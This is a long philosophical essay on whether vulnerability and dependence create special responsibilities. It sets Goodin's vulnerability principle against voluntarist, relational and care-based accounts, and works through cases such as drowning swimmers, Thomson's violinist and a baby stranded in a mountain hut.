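# Vulnerability and dependence as sources of special responsibility

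## Special responsibilities, vulnerability and consent

A special responsibility is a duty that a person or organisation owes to particular people because of its relationship to them. For example, a lifeguard who agreed to watch a pool has a special responsibility to the people swimming in it. A man walking alone beside a river has made no such agreement, but if he sees a swimmer go under, almost everyone thinks that he too must help, at least if he can do so without much danger. Philosophers disagree about whether his duty is the same kind as the lifeguard's, and about whether anyone can acquire a special responsibility without accepting it.

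The usual view is that the passer-by has only a natural duty, which, like the duty not to injure people, everyone owes to everyone else simply as a person. Samuel Scheffler's lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) describes ordinary morality as including some responsibilities to other people as such, and further, often much greater ones within families, friendships and social groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* ("obligation" and "responsibility" mean the same thing here) discusses someone in the passer-by's position, on the bank of a river in which another person is drowning. Being on the bank matters only because he can help from there. Anyone else on that spot would have the same duty, and so would someone far away who could start a rescue machine by pressing a button.

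If a stronger swimmer is sunbathing closer to the person in trouble, the sunbather has an excellent reason to dive in, but that doesn't release the lifeguard from her duty. Unlike the passer-by, who had no duty to be at the river, the lifeguard also had duties before anything went wrong. She had to watch the water and not leave at lunchtime without a replacement.

Philosophers express this difference in terms of reasons. A reason is agent-neutral if anyone who was able to act on it would have it too; otherwise it is agent-relative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter could buy Mary a meal that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment is a reason for Peter to buy it, and for Paul too if he is able to pay. But if Peter's friendship with Mary gives him a further reason, Paul, who isn't her friend, doesn't share it. That further reason is agent-relative, and so are special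 responsibilities as most people understand them. This is a problem for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. If Peter could do slightly more good by feeding a stranger, a consequentialist has to say that he should, unless neglecting Mary would later do enough harm to outweigh the extra good.

The river case makes the line between special and natural duties look firmer than it is. The line depends on which facts count as "how one stands" to another person. A promise counts, but being nearest apparently doesn't, and the encyclopedia concedes that anyone who believes in special obligations must explain why being well placed to help isn't itself a kind of status. If the passer-by is the only other person for ten miles, the swimmer's life depends on him alone. This may seem to tie him to the swimmer in roughly the way that the lifeguard's job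 ties her to the people in the pool.

### Where special responsibilities come from

Voluntarists hold that special responsibilities arise only from the bearer's own voluntary acts, most clearly from promises and contracts. Proponents of this view, also called the consent-based account, worry about loading people with extra burdens they never chose, a concern that Scheffler developed into a general objection. Hardly anyone is a voluntarist about all duties. A voluntarist can agree that a passer-by must rescue a drowning swimmer, and deny only that he owes the swimmer more than he would owe any other drowning person.

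The difficulty for voluntarism is that people seem to have special responsibilities they never agreed to take on. Nobody contracts with his parents to receive care in infancy and return it when they are old. Some voluntarists answer that consent can be tacit, as John Locke did in 1690 when he argued that anyone who enjoys part of a country's territory thereby consents to its government. A. John Simmons, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, set conditions on tacit consent. The person must know that consent is in question, know what counts as consent and by when it must be given, and be able to refuse without extreme hardship. Small children can't meet these conditions. A less strict voluntarist can treat many small choices as together making a commitment, even though none of them was a promise, which seems about right for friendship. But this still doesn't explain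 a daughter's duty to her mother, so the voluntarist has to deny the duty or give up the theory.

The rival answer is that the other person's dependence creates the duty, whether or not anybody accepted it. Robert Goodin gave this answer its best-known form in 1985, when he proposed that all special responsibilities are duties to protect those who are especially vulnerable to our choices. It easily fits the case of the small child, since a newborn needs feeding even though nobody has promised it anything. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in their edited collection *Vulnerability*, take vulnerability seriously without going as far as Goodin. They distinguish the view that vulnerability is the source of a duty from the view that it is only a sign of some other claim, such as a need or a threatened harm. They find the second view more plausible, though they don't argue for it there. If vulnerability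 is only a sign, we still have to work out what the underlying claim is and who has the duty to meet it.

Other philosophers think special responsibilities come from the relationship itself rather than from consent or dependence. On this view, a friend owes things because they are a friend, not because they struck a bargain or are the nearest source of help. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert, 2008) summarises Scheffler's version, in which some relationships are valuable for their own sake and give rise to "underived" special responsibilities. The argument is that people have good reason to value certain relationships, and that part of valuing a relationship is treating it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. So people have good reason to see themselves as having special responsibilities,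 whether or not they chose them.

Scheffler's argument depends a good deal on what counts as a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reading group whose organisers enrol everybody on the west side of town. The group is worthwhile, and a well-read neighbour might both enjoy and improve it, but she breaks no obligation by staying at home. The argument needs to explain why daughters have special responsibilities and she does not, and the idea of a relationship worth valuing doesn't seem enough on its own to explain this.

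Philosophers also disagree about whether special responsibilities reduce to general duties. Reductionists think that each one is a general duty applied to a particular case, such as the duty to keep one's word, return benefits or protect the vulnerable. The relationship only determines to whom the duty is owed. Goodin is a reductionist in this sense, and so is a voluntarist who traces every special responsibility to promising, though the two may disagree about consent. Non-reductionists hold that the relationship itself creates the duty. Reductionism is easier to reconcile with the ideal of impartiality, because its principles apply to everyone alike. It has nonetheless become the minority view, largely because people don't think of their friends as instances of a general principle. But non-reductionists have trouble explaining some rescues. If a man saves his drowning friend instead of a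 drowning stranger, and the friendship gave him his reason, he seems to have jumped in to save the friendship. One repair is to say that the friend's need provides the reason and the friendship strengthens it. That may well be correct, but it concedes a lot to people who base special responsibilities on need.

### Vulnerability and dependence

"Vulnerability" and "dependence" are close in meaning, and writers often conflate them. In his *Foreword* to a 2018 issue of an Australian law journal, Jonathan Herring usefully defines vulnerability as facing a risk and lacking the resources to avoid it, or to respond adequately if it occurs. Dependence is narrower, and Susan Dodds, in her chapter of the volume by Mackenzie and colleagues, treats it as the kind of vulnerability that calls for support from a specific person or a few specific people.

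Everyone past middle age is vulnerable to the effects of ageing, but many people in their eighties depend on nobody for their care. Dodds also considers a woman who rents a home alone and loses her job. She is vulnerable to homelessness, but if she has insurance for lost income or a claim to public housing, she may not come to depend on anyone. If officials decide that she isn't eligible, she may come to depend on a particular person to take her in or argue her case. In Dodds's sense, the housing system was her protection against dependence. It seems reasonable, though, to use the term "dependence" more widely, since someone can need a particular organisation or machine just as badly when nothing else can replace it.

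The distinction between vulnerability and dependence matters for responsibility because a duty to protect has to fall on somebody. Every swimmer in a river is vulnerable to drowning, but we can't tell from that alone who should do anything about it. When a swimmer is going under and depends on a passer-by for rescue, we can identify the passer-by as the person who should help.

Some theorists go further and deny that vulnerability varies from person to person. The legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman argued in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that it is "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". Everyone, however rich or healthy, has a body that can fail and a life that other people can upset. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, Fineman rejects all talk of "vulnerable populations", even for children. She holds that people differ instead in their resilience, which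 they get from relationships and institutions that the law helps to shape. On her view, the state is therefore chiefly responsible for making sure that those institutions work justly.

This also matters for relationships of unequal power. Fineman (2017), in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, points out that parents and children, or employers and employees, can't be equals in the relevant respects and perhaps shouldn't be. She thinks the law handles these relationships badly. Sometimes it treats the parties as equals, for example by viewing a job as a contract between parties with the same bargaining power. In other cases it holds that equality doesn't apply, and then takes little responsibility for how the weaker party fares. She would prefer the law to set fair terms for the inequality.

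Fineman's suspicion of labels has some support from medical research. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, discuss the Belmont Report of 1979, an American statement of principles for research on human beings, which singled out racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions for special attention. Labelling groups in this way can lead ethics committees to exclude them from studies. Doctors then know less about how treatments work in, say, children or pregnant women, and the people the committees meant to protect get worse care.

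Still, a committee that regards everyone as equally vulnerable has no way of deciding whom to look after first. For special responsibilities the more ordinary sense of the word, in which some people are specially exposed, is hard to do without. A particular person is vulnerable to somebody's choices, with respect to some interest or other, and one can ask whether that somebody owes her anything. Fineman could redescribe the drowning swimmer as a person whose resilience has run out. But "resilience" would then have to carry all the distinctions that "vulnerability" used to carry, and it is unclear what anyone would have gained beyond a less insulting word. (That might be worth having.)

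Rogers and colleagues keep both senses by sorting vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body and needing other people. For example, everyone who goes without food is liable to hunger. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as a family having to live in emergency accommodation after a flood. This vulnerability passes in a few weeks if the family has insurance and a government that helps, but in a poor country with little aid it may be more or less permanent.

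Pathogenic vulnerability is vulnerability produced by a damaging relationship or social arrangement, including one that was supposed to help. (The same three philosophers class it as a subset of situational vulnerability in the 2013 volume, which makes little difference.) Their main example is an Australian policy. In 2007 an official inquiry reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, and stressed the importance of local control over the response. The federal government instead declared an emergency. It passed or amended five laws, restricted where Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments, and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act to allow the measures. Some communities welcomed some of the measures, but the board that reviewed the policy reported "intense hurt and anger" at treatment that other Australians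 would never face, and found that resistance had made the measures less effective.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that the policy left Aboriginal people more exposed to legal penalties and to official intrusion into their homes, and that in many cases there was little evidence it made children safer. Little evidence of a benefit doesn't prove there was none, and their judgement relies heavily on reviews of how the government went about the policy. These limits don't undermine their more general point that even a well-meaning protector can become a source of the exposure that called for protection. They therefore want protection to restore people's control over their own lives where possible, and they count a measure that weakens that control as a danger in itself.

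Goodin's theory, critics' thought experiments against it, and Eva Kittay's care ethics, which draws partly on her life with her disabled daughter, all bear on whether dependence can give someone a responsibility they never agreed to. The disabled people's movement for independent living and the old republican example of the kindly master raise the question of when protection wrongs the person protected. The chatbots, lawsuits, trials and laws of 2023 to 2026 raise the questions of who owes protection to people who depend on AI systems, whether an AI system could owe it, and whether anyone can provide it without making the dependence worse.

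## Goodin's 1985 proposal: every special responsibility protects the vulnerable

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin begins with special responsibilities that almost everyone accepts, such as those towards children, clients, friends and people to whom we have made promises, and looks for what they have in common. He argues that in each case somebody depends on us. If he is right, we have many more special responsibilities than we usually suppose, since far more people depend on us than we have ever made promises to. Goodin welcomed this result because he wanted to show people who already accept strong duties to their families that the same reasoning commits them to supporting the welfare state and foreign aid.

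### The principle

*The Vulnerability Principle*, a post about the book on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, summarizes Goodin's idea. We acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to our choices and actions, or otherwise dependent on them. Goodin thinks the responsibility is roughly proportional to how far the other person depends on us alone.

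To call someone vulnerable in this sense, we have to say what the harm would be and who could cause or prevent it. A tenant is vulnerable to her landlord with respect to her home, and to her doctor with respect to her health. The harm can come from an action, such as the landlord changing the locks, or from an omission, such as the doctor never reading her test results. But the other person must have a real choice about whether the harm happens. Goodin remarks that it would be odd to call a condemned man vulnerable to the hangman, because he will be hanged anyway.

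In one of the blog's examples, an airline passenger stops breathing. A nurse on board has a much heavier responsibility than a philosopher who never learned resuscitation, although the passenger's need is the same whoever is nearby. Goodin says the crucial factor is "your special ability to help".

As Soofi (2026) points out in *Vulnerability as a normative concept*, Goodin also restricts his principle to "vital interests", such as food, clothing and shelter, since a duty to protect every interest we could set back would be far too broad. The principle rests on a form of consequentialism concerned with people's welfare. On this view, I should attend to the interests of someone who depends on me because my choices make the most difference there, not because those interests count for more than anyone else's.

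### From promises to families

Promises should be the voluntarist's best case, because nobody has to make one and courts almost never enforce a contract signed under coercion. Goodin agrees that a promise is a voluntary act, but he denies that this is why it binds. Suppose Anna promises to drive Ben to hospital on Tuesday for an operation, and Ben cancels his taxi. By Tuesday, he will miss the operation if she doesn't turn up. On Goodin's account, Anna must turn up because Ben depends on her, and her promise was only how he came to depend on her.

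*Promises and Contracts*, another of the blog's posts, connects this with the law on reliance. A man who realises that someone has made an innocent mistake about who owns his property can have a duty to correct them, though he has promised nothing. Similarly, a company that sells a dangerous product may be liable to people who use it, even if they have no contract with the company.

These cases show that reliance can create a duty without a promise, but it doesn't always. According to legend, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his afternoon walk. If one of them missed a coach because Kant had stayed at home with a book, it would be strange to blame Kant. Unlike Anna, he never invited anyone to rely on him. Goodin could answer that missing a coach doesn't threaten a vital interest, but most broken promises don't either. If I promise to return your novel by Friday, I should return it even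 though your food, clothing and shelter don't depend on it. The duty to keep everyday promises therefore seems to rest at least partly on the voluntary act of promising, rather than on dependence alone.

Goodin is more convincing about the professions. *Professional Responsibilities* reports three features of professional work that he thinks a contract can't fully explain. Clients have little room to negotiate, because most of the terms are standard. Professionals may normally choose whom to serve, but they must respond to a request for help in an emergency. A therapist who wants to end treatment must give notice and allow the client time to find someone else. These features make sense if the duties exist to protect the weaker party. The client usually knows much less than the professional, is seeking something basic such as health, and has fewer alternatives.

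A voluntarist can reply that the therapist knowingly accepted the profession's rules as a package when she joined. That seems right, and it explains why she in particular has these duties. It doesn't explain why the rules make it harder for therapists than for clients to end the relationship.

Marriage is similar. Most couples choose to marry, but their vows specify remarkably little, with no schedule of services and no penalties for late delivery. The ceremony also seems to matter less than a voluntarist would expect. Two people who have shared a home and their money for twenty years owe each other much of what spouses do, because they have put themselves in each other's power emotionally, financially and physically. Goodin thinks that a wedding mostly ratifies and publicises a dependence of this kind. (He would have more trouble with a couple who marry after three weeks and don't yet depend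 on each other for anything.)

The theory fits small children best. *Parental Responsibility* recounts Goodin's view that somebody has to look after an infant, and that each society settles who, usually the biological parents. "Whoever is picked out" has the responsibility because the child is helpless. Dependence explains why anyone has a duty to the child, and Goodin relies on social convention to explain why a particular person has it. A voluntarist could say that consent sometimes also explains why that person has the duty.

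Elderly parents fit Goodin's proposal less well. He observes that a daughter's duty to her mother isn't like a trader's debt, since she can't discharge it by refunding the cost of her upbringing. But *Health Without Care?*, an article on the responsibilities of health workers in poorly served places, objects that Goodin's own explanation, the mother's vulnerability, doesn't show why her children should have larger responsibilities than average. If the daughter lives two hundred miles away, the mother may depend more on the man next door. Perhaps he does nothing because he expects the daughter to come, so the mother does depend on her daughter. But he expects this because he already thinks it is the daughter's job, which is what Goodin had to explain.

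Goodin also considers duties to strangers. *The Stranger Ethic* describes a case he took from the political theorist Richard Flathman, in which a seriously injured man tells the only person nearby to call an ambulance. The bystander must call whether or not he consents, but a voluntarist can treat him like the passer-by at the river. Goodin's remarks on hospitality are more interesting. In ancient times, when travel was dangerous and there were few places to stay, people took the duty to shelter travellers very seriously. Now that travellers can find a hotel, hardly anyone thinks he must take in a stranger, but the duty returns when a snowstorm closes the road. Its strength depends on how much travellers need the shelter, even though nobody's promises have changed.

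### One rescuer, then five

Most people who need help could get it from more than one source, so Goodin needs an account of how to divide the responsibility. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a swimmer will certainly drown without help, but has a 90% chance of surviving if anyone goes in after her, however many rescuers go in. A man on the bank is deciding whether to dive in.

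| Who else is on the bank (illustrative figures) | Her chance if he dives in | Her chance if he stays put | Difference he makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Four others, each as likely as not to dive in | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Four others, who are plainly not going to move | 90% | 0% | 90 points |

The man makes so little difference in the second row because, if the four others decide independently, there is a one-in-sixteen chance that they all stay put. If his responsibility were proportional to that difference, four hesitant companions would reduce it to a sixteenth of what it was. Each of the five can reason this way, and if they all act on it, the swimmer drowns even though each has neglected only a small responsibility. Dividing the responsibility by five is no better, because a fifth of a rescue would not save the swimmer.

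The figures measure only how much control the man has over the outcome, but his responsibility also depends on the stakes. If the river were carrying off only the swimmer's hat, he could raise the chance of recovering it by 90 points and still reasonably choose not to go in.

Goodin solves this by looking at the group. Together the five can raise the swimmer's chance from nothing to 90%, so as a group they have a responsibility to organise a rescue, and each has a responsibility to play a part in it, which may be as small as shouting "You go, I'll phone for help." Organisation matters even more when rescuers can get in each other's way. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach, none obviously nearer or stronger than the rest, who would probably cause several drownings if they all plunged in together. They need a lifeguard,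 and once they have one they should normally keep out of her way. Goodin even thinks that bathers who want to swim without having to rescue each other have a duty to appoint a lifeguard.

Having a lifeguard carries a risk, because everyone else may conclude that they are no longer responsible for rescues. Goodin therefore adds back-up responsibilities. If the lifeguard fails for any reason, the duty passes to the other people on the beach. They are then in the position of the man in the third row of the table, who has as much responsibility as if he were alone. Similarly, a parent who leaves a child with a babysitter must still make sure that the babysitter is capable of the job. In a later lecture at Stockholm University, Goodin argued that we have no general duty to help other people do their duty, but that we arguably have a duty to let them do it.

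Goodin writes in the 1988 article that the lifeguard's special responsibility comes wholly from her appointment. This looks like a retreat from the book, in which such responsibilities come from dependence. The two views are partly compatible, because people who know there is a lifeguard stop watching the water, and the swimmers then depend on her. But she has the responsibility from the start of her first shift, before anyone has stopped watching, which suggests that the appointment by itself gives her some responsibility.

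### Outsiders, foreigners and future people

Besides the voluntarist's objection, Scheffler described a distributive objection, made on behalf of people who don't benefit from special responsibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if I owe more to my friends and relatives than to other people, I can apparently justify helping them even when outsiders need help more. A child with devoted and wealthy relatives has many people with special duties to her, while an orphan may have none, so the child who already has more also gets more help. One reply is that special duties add to what we owe insiders without reducing what we owe anyone else. Insiders also carry the burden of looking after one another. This may reassure the relatives, but it does little for the orphan, who may still have no one with special duties to her.

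Goodin has a better answer. He thinks the orphan also has a claim on whoever is able to look after her, and that her claim is stronger because she has no relatives. He regards special responsibilities as "distributed general duties", a way of sharing out work that everyone owes to everyone. For example, a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor because patients would do badly if every doctor gave each of them a few minutes. If a clerk forgets to assign a patient, all the doctors become responsible for him.

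The 1988 article applies this to fellow citizens. Goodin notices that in some ways we must treat foreigners better than our compatriots, although people usually assume the opposite. Under international law as he describes it, a government may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners who live in the country. It may dam a river when this harms its own people downstream, but not when it harms people across a border.

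Comparing a country to a club, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, does not explain this well. On that view, guest workers who have contributed for years should be full members, and people born with severe disabilities, who may always take out more than they put in, should have no claim at all. Countries generally deny guest workers full membership and recognize the claims of people with severe disabilities, and nearly everyone approves of the latter. Goodin concludes that borders, like the hospital's lists, match each person with a protector.

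Refugees are like the patient the clerk forgot. States are together responsible for giving them a home, although no single state has to take any particular refugee. In the meantime, it is wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims hard at the expense of people who have no state to speak for them. If a poor state has more people than it can look after, other states should help it or redistribute resources. Because the actual system falls so far short of this, Goodin thinks that putting compatriots first is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

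This is a good answer to the distributive objection, but it makes special responsibilities rather fragile, since we have them only as a means of looking after everyone. If a neighbour would bring up a man's son slightly better than he does, it's unclear why the man should keep raising him. Goodin would say that he should because people who have been given a job should normally do it, and whether to reassign it is a separate question, but most fathers would probably want a stronger reason.

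Goodin extends his theory to future people, animals and the natural environment. Future people are about as vulnerable to us as anyone could be, since we could leave them a ruined planet and they can't make agreements with us or do anything for us in return. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* counts this wider scope as an advantage over the consent-based account, arguing that we can give our consent only to other moral agents. A voluntarist might answer that someone who adopts a dog has chosen to take on a responsibility, even though the dog isn't aware of it. With future people, though, it becomes less clear that the responsibility is special. Everyone alive has some power over those who will live later, and a duty that all of us owe to all of them is hard to distinguish from a natural duty.

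### When to end the dependence

Goodin thinks that some kinds of dependence expose people to exploitation, and that we should try to remove these dependencies as well as protect people while they last. For example, a widow whose brother-in-law pays her rent meets Goodin's four conditions for an exploitable dependence: he has much more power in the relationship than she has, she needs the money for a vital interest, nobody else will provide it, and he can stop paying whenever he likes.

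Exploitation of this kind requires all four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. If the widow's sister would also pay the rent, the brother-in-law would no longer be the only supplier. If the law obliged him to pay, he would lose his discretion. The widow would still need the money in either case, but he could no longer demand whatever he liked in return.

This is central to Goodin's defence of the welfare state. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), he argues that public welfare can satisfy the conditions of a morally acceptable dependency, unlike more individual ways of helping. He directed *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (1985) at people who wanted to replace state assistance with "self-reliance". He pointed out that in practice this meant relying on one's family, and that families necessarily have discretion over what they give, while officials who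 administer welfare rights need not. If the widow is entitled to help with her rent, a clerk has to provide it whether or not he likes her.

"Need not" is an important qualification, because an official who decides whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work has plenty of discretion, and the state may well be the only supplier. Goodin's argument therefore supports only a welfare state with clear, enforceable entitlements, and some actual welfare offices would do badly by his standard. Nor is it an argument for getting rid of dependence altogether. That would end exploitation, but it's hard to see how people could be friends if nobody could ever be hurt by anyone else's choices.

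### Suitors, rivals and friends

A man proposes to a woman, and his happiness for years depends on her answer. A grocer will go bankrupt if a competitor opens across the street. Both men are vulnerable to someone else's choice, but the woman is entitled to refuse and the competitor to open his shop. The philosopher Ulrika Carlsson has argued that people can justifiably resent someone for not returning their love. But *Unrequited love, self-victimisation and the target of appropriate resentment* explains that even she regards this as resentment of a harm, not a wrong, because the other person had no duty to protect them from it.

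Goodin's restriction to vital interests more or less excludes the suitor, since a broken heart isn't a lack of food or shelter, but it doesn't exclude the grocer, who pays for his food and shelter out of the shop's profits. A better reply is that the competitor is the wrong person to protect the grocer. Customers gain from lower prices, and the grocer won't starve if there is decent unemployment benefit. The competitor does his share by paying taxes. He and the woman also have smaller duties, such as not spreading lies about the grocer's meat and not giving the suitor false hope.

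But suppose the suitor will starve himself to death unless she marries him. Now a vital interest is at stake, and only she can protect it. Goodin could reply that her interest in choosing whom to marry is surely vital too and must be weighed against his. But most of us think she is entitled to refuse whatever the result of that weighing. If so, we need to know what people are entitled to before we can work out what their vulnerability requires of others. Coercion raises a similar problem. A kidnapper who falls ill may depend on his captive for care, and Eva Kittay later revised Goodin's theory partly to exclude such demands.

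Panitch and Horne make a related complaint in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*. They call vulnerability "a mere middle-man", because our reason to act must come from the threatened harm or the unmet need behind it. Soofi agrees, and thinks that vital interests and consequentialism are what really justify the responsibilities in Goodin's theory. This seems right, but it weakens the theory less than it might appear to, because Goodin can use need to explain why someone should prevent the harm and vulnerability to identify who should. Panitch and Horne are mainly concerned with whether vulnerability can justify public health care, and they don't deny its value in explaining personal duties to people who depend on us.

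Another worry is that the theory demands too much. Anyone with savings could give them away to people in desperate need, and there would always be more such people. Many moral theories require us to protect important interests only "at not too high a cost". *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* examines this condition and argues that costs to the helper aren't the only ones that matter. Goodin's principle has no such condition. His reply again relies on the group. He considers well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't. Although it might seem that they should send all their own food to starving people in Africa, Goodin thinks that they needn't try to do everything themselves, and that one of their more important duties is to organise politically so that the whole community does its part.

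This works well enough if the politics succeeds. If it fails, the back-up responsibilities arise, because Goodin holds that they do so whatever the reason for the default. A Swede whose government does nothing is in much the same position as the man whose four companions won't move, except that millions of people need help. Goodin seems to need some limit on how much helpers must give up, and he can't easily get it from vulnerability, since starving people are no less vulnerable when helping them requires a large sacrifice.

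Goodin regards state welfare as morally on a par with what we do for our families and friends. In an exchange with Goodin, *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), the political scientist Jeffrey Obler challenged the idea that our responsibilities to needy strangers and to our families come from the same source. Non-reductionists make a similar objection about friends. Suppose a man's friend is healthy, rich and popular, and is getting married. The friend isn't in any danger, but it would still be wrong for the man to miss the wedding for a football match.

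Goodin's best reply is that friends are vulnerable to each other in a way that strangers aren't. John Stuart Mill thought that few hurts are greater than being let down in an hour of need by someone we habitually relied on. A wedding isn't an hour of need, but the bridegroom will mind if his friend is absent, and he won't mind that strangers are. This vulnerability also explains why we seem to owe more to old friends than to new ones.

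But the bridegroom would presumably be hurt because he thinks that a friend ought to have come. If so, his vulnerability depends on an obligation that already exists, and it can't be the source of that obligation. Goodin might answer that some of the hurt comes first, because people simply miss their friends, whatever they think their friends owe them. Perhaps this is enough to create an initial obligation, which expectations then build on. But it isn't obviously enough in the wedding case, because the bridegroom may be too busy to miss anyone.

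## The violinist and the stranded infant: must a responsibility be accepted?

Friends and spouses usually depend on each other and have also committed themselves to each other, so it is hard to tell from these relationships whether dependence or commitment creates the responsibility. A better test is a case in which someone's life depends on a person who has agreed to nothing. Two such cases seem to support opposite answers.

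In *A Defense of Abortion*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) asks you to imagine waking up in bed, back to back with a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney ailment, and only you have the right blood type to help. The Society of Music Lovers has therefore kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into your kidneys. If you unplug yourself he will die, but if you stay in bed for nine months he will recover. Thomson thinks it would be very kind of you to stay, but that you don't have to.

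The second case is invented. A woman crossing a mountain pass shelters from a storm in a hut, where she finds a baby boy and a cupboard full of infant formula. Whoever left him has gone, and snow will block the path for a week. She never agreed to look after him, just as you never agreed to lend the violinist your kidneys. But if she let him starve, almost everyone would think she had done something terrible.

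Goodin derives special responsibilities from dependence, so he can easily explain why the woman must feed the baby but has trouble explaining why you may leave the violinist. Voluntarists can easily explain why you may leave, but have trouble explaining why she must feed the baby.

### What Thomson's case shows

Thomson wanted to show that abortion can be permissible even if a fetus is a person from conception, a premise she rejected but granted for the sake of argument. Her opponents reasoned that every person has a right to life, which outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body. The violinist is a person too, so by the same reasoning you could never unplug him. Thomson concludes that a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body, even when one needs it to stay alive. Similarly, if only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand could save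 her from a fever, she would have no right to have him fly in from the West Coast.

Thomson accepts that you sometimes ought to help. If the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, at no risk to your health, it would be "indecent" to unplug him. Fonda ought to help if he only has to walk across the room. But she says refusing would still not be unjust, because neither patient has a right to the help. She compares this to a boy who eats a whole box of chocolates in front of his little brother. He is treating his brother unjustly if the box was a present to both of them, but he is merely greedy if it was his alone.

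Boonin (1997) reads this as an argument that carrying a pregnancy to term is a form of good Samaritanism, which means generously giving help to which the other person has no right. Thomson distinguishes the Good Samaritan from the "Minimally Decent" one, who will at least phone the police when he hears someone being murdered. She thinks we must all be minimally decent, but that nobody has to give up nine months of his life to keep a stranger alive.

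Thomson's account of rights sounds odd when we apply it to the hut, since calling the woman merely callous seems too weak if she leaves the formula in the cupboard. Many people would say that the baby had a right to it. Thomson resists this because she thinks a right shouldn't disappear as it becomes harder to satisfy. But she adds that the choice of word matters little, since anyone who insists that the violinist has a right to the single hour must still admit that he has no right to nine years.

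Thomson also saw that her opponents could make more of dependence than they had, by arguing that a fetus depends on its mother in a way that gives her a special responsibility for it, which you don't have for the violinist. She replies that we have no such responsibility for a person "unless we have assumed it, explicitly or implicitly". Parents who take a baby home instead of putting it up for adoption have assumed responsibility for it, and can't withdraw their support when they find it difficult to go on. But if a couple took all reasonable precautions against having a child, their biological relationship to it doesn't make them responsible.

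She offers very little argument for this. The violinist case shows that extreme dependence doesn't always create a duty to make an extreme sacrifice. It doesn't show that only acceptance can create a special responsibility, so a voluntarist needs a separate argument for that.

### Three ways to accept a responsibility

Samuel Scheffler sets out such an argument in *Families, Nations and Strangers*, where he calls it the voluntarist objection, without endorsing it. He describes it as an objection on behalf of the person who has to carry out the duties. Relationships take time, money and effort, and it seems unreasonable to impose these burdens on someone merely because he belongs to a group or stands in some relation to another person. He must have done something to take them on, such as accepting the duties themselves, choosing to enter the relationship, or at least choosing to accept its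 benefits.

The objection gains force because people attach duties to all sorts of positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a concentration camp commandant, whose role supposedly obliged him to kill as many Jews as possible. He had no moral duty to do that, so the voluntarist can ask why other people's expectations should bind a daughter or a citizen. But the commandant may well have volunteered, and volunteering wouldn't have given him a duty to kill anyone either. The example therefore shows that expectations aren't enough to create a duty, but not that consent is the missing condition.

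Voluntarists disagree about what counts as consent. The strictest recognise only explicit promises and contracts. Their view explains why a borrower must repay a loan and why a lifeguard must stay at the pool, but it does not easily explain the duties of close friends, who rarely promise to take them on.

Others follow Locke and allow consent to be tacit, which works in some everyday cases. If a committee chair proposes that Tom take the minutes and asks for objections by Friday, and Tom says nothing, he has probably agreed. But citizenship, the case Locke had in mind, probably doesn't meet Simmons's conditions. Most citizens never learn that anyone is asking for their consent. No state announces which act would count as refusing or sets a deadline for it, and emigrating can cause extreme hardship. Friendship doesn't meet the conditions much better. It also seems wrong to describe friends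 as parties to an unspoken contract, since friends, as Aristotle said, care about each other for the other's own sake.

The most flexible voluntarists count a series of small acts as a commitment. On their view, a man who for years has confided in a friend, borrowed her car and visited her in hospital has committed himself to her, though he couldn't say on which day. This covers friends and most parents, but not siblings, or children's duties to their parents. Scheffler observes that people can neither enter nor leave those relationships voluntarily. Even his loosest condition, accepting benefits, doesn't help much, because a baby can't decline the benefits it receives.

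Elizabeth Brake, a voluntarist whose work Lindsey Porter discusses in her doctoral thesis, tries to make this less embarrassing by suggesting that unchosen duties to one's family may be duties of virtue, which nobody can claim as a right. A daughter who never visits her mother would then be like Thomson's greedy boy, open to criticism but not guilty of an injustice. That seems plausible for visits, but Brake agrees that it fails for young children, because they have a right to their parents' care. She therefore has to show that parents have accepted their responsibilities, which is difficult when a man wants nothing to do with his child.

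### Having caused the dependence

Perhaps such a man is responsible because he helped to bring the child into existence. James Lindemann Nelson, quoted in *A lost cause?* (Baron, 2020), thinks this follows from common sense. If you run over your neighbour with your motorcycle, it is up to you to make matters right, whether or not you ever agreed to. Children are born needing almost everything, and their parents put them in that position.

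Thomson had already tried to limit this argument. If she opens a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, he doesn't acquire a right to stay, even though she knew that burglars exist. In another example, people-seeds drift through the air like pollen and take root in carpets. You fit the best mesh screens available, but one is defective, and a person starts growing in your living room. Thomson thinks the person-plant has no right to use your house. The burglar is a poor comparison because he can leave. The person-plant is closer to a fetus, but it is so unfamiliar that it's hard to be confident in our judgments about it. Thomson concludes only that the argument from causation doesn't cover all pregnancies.

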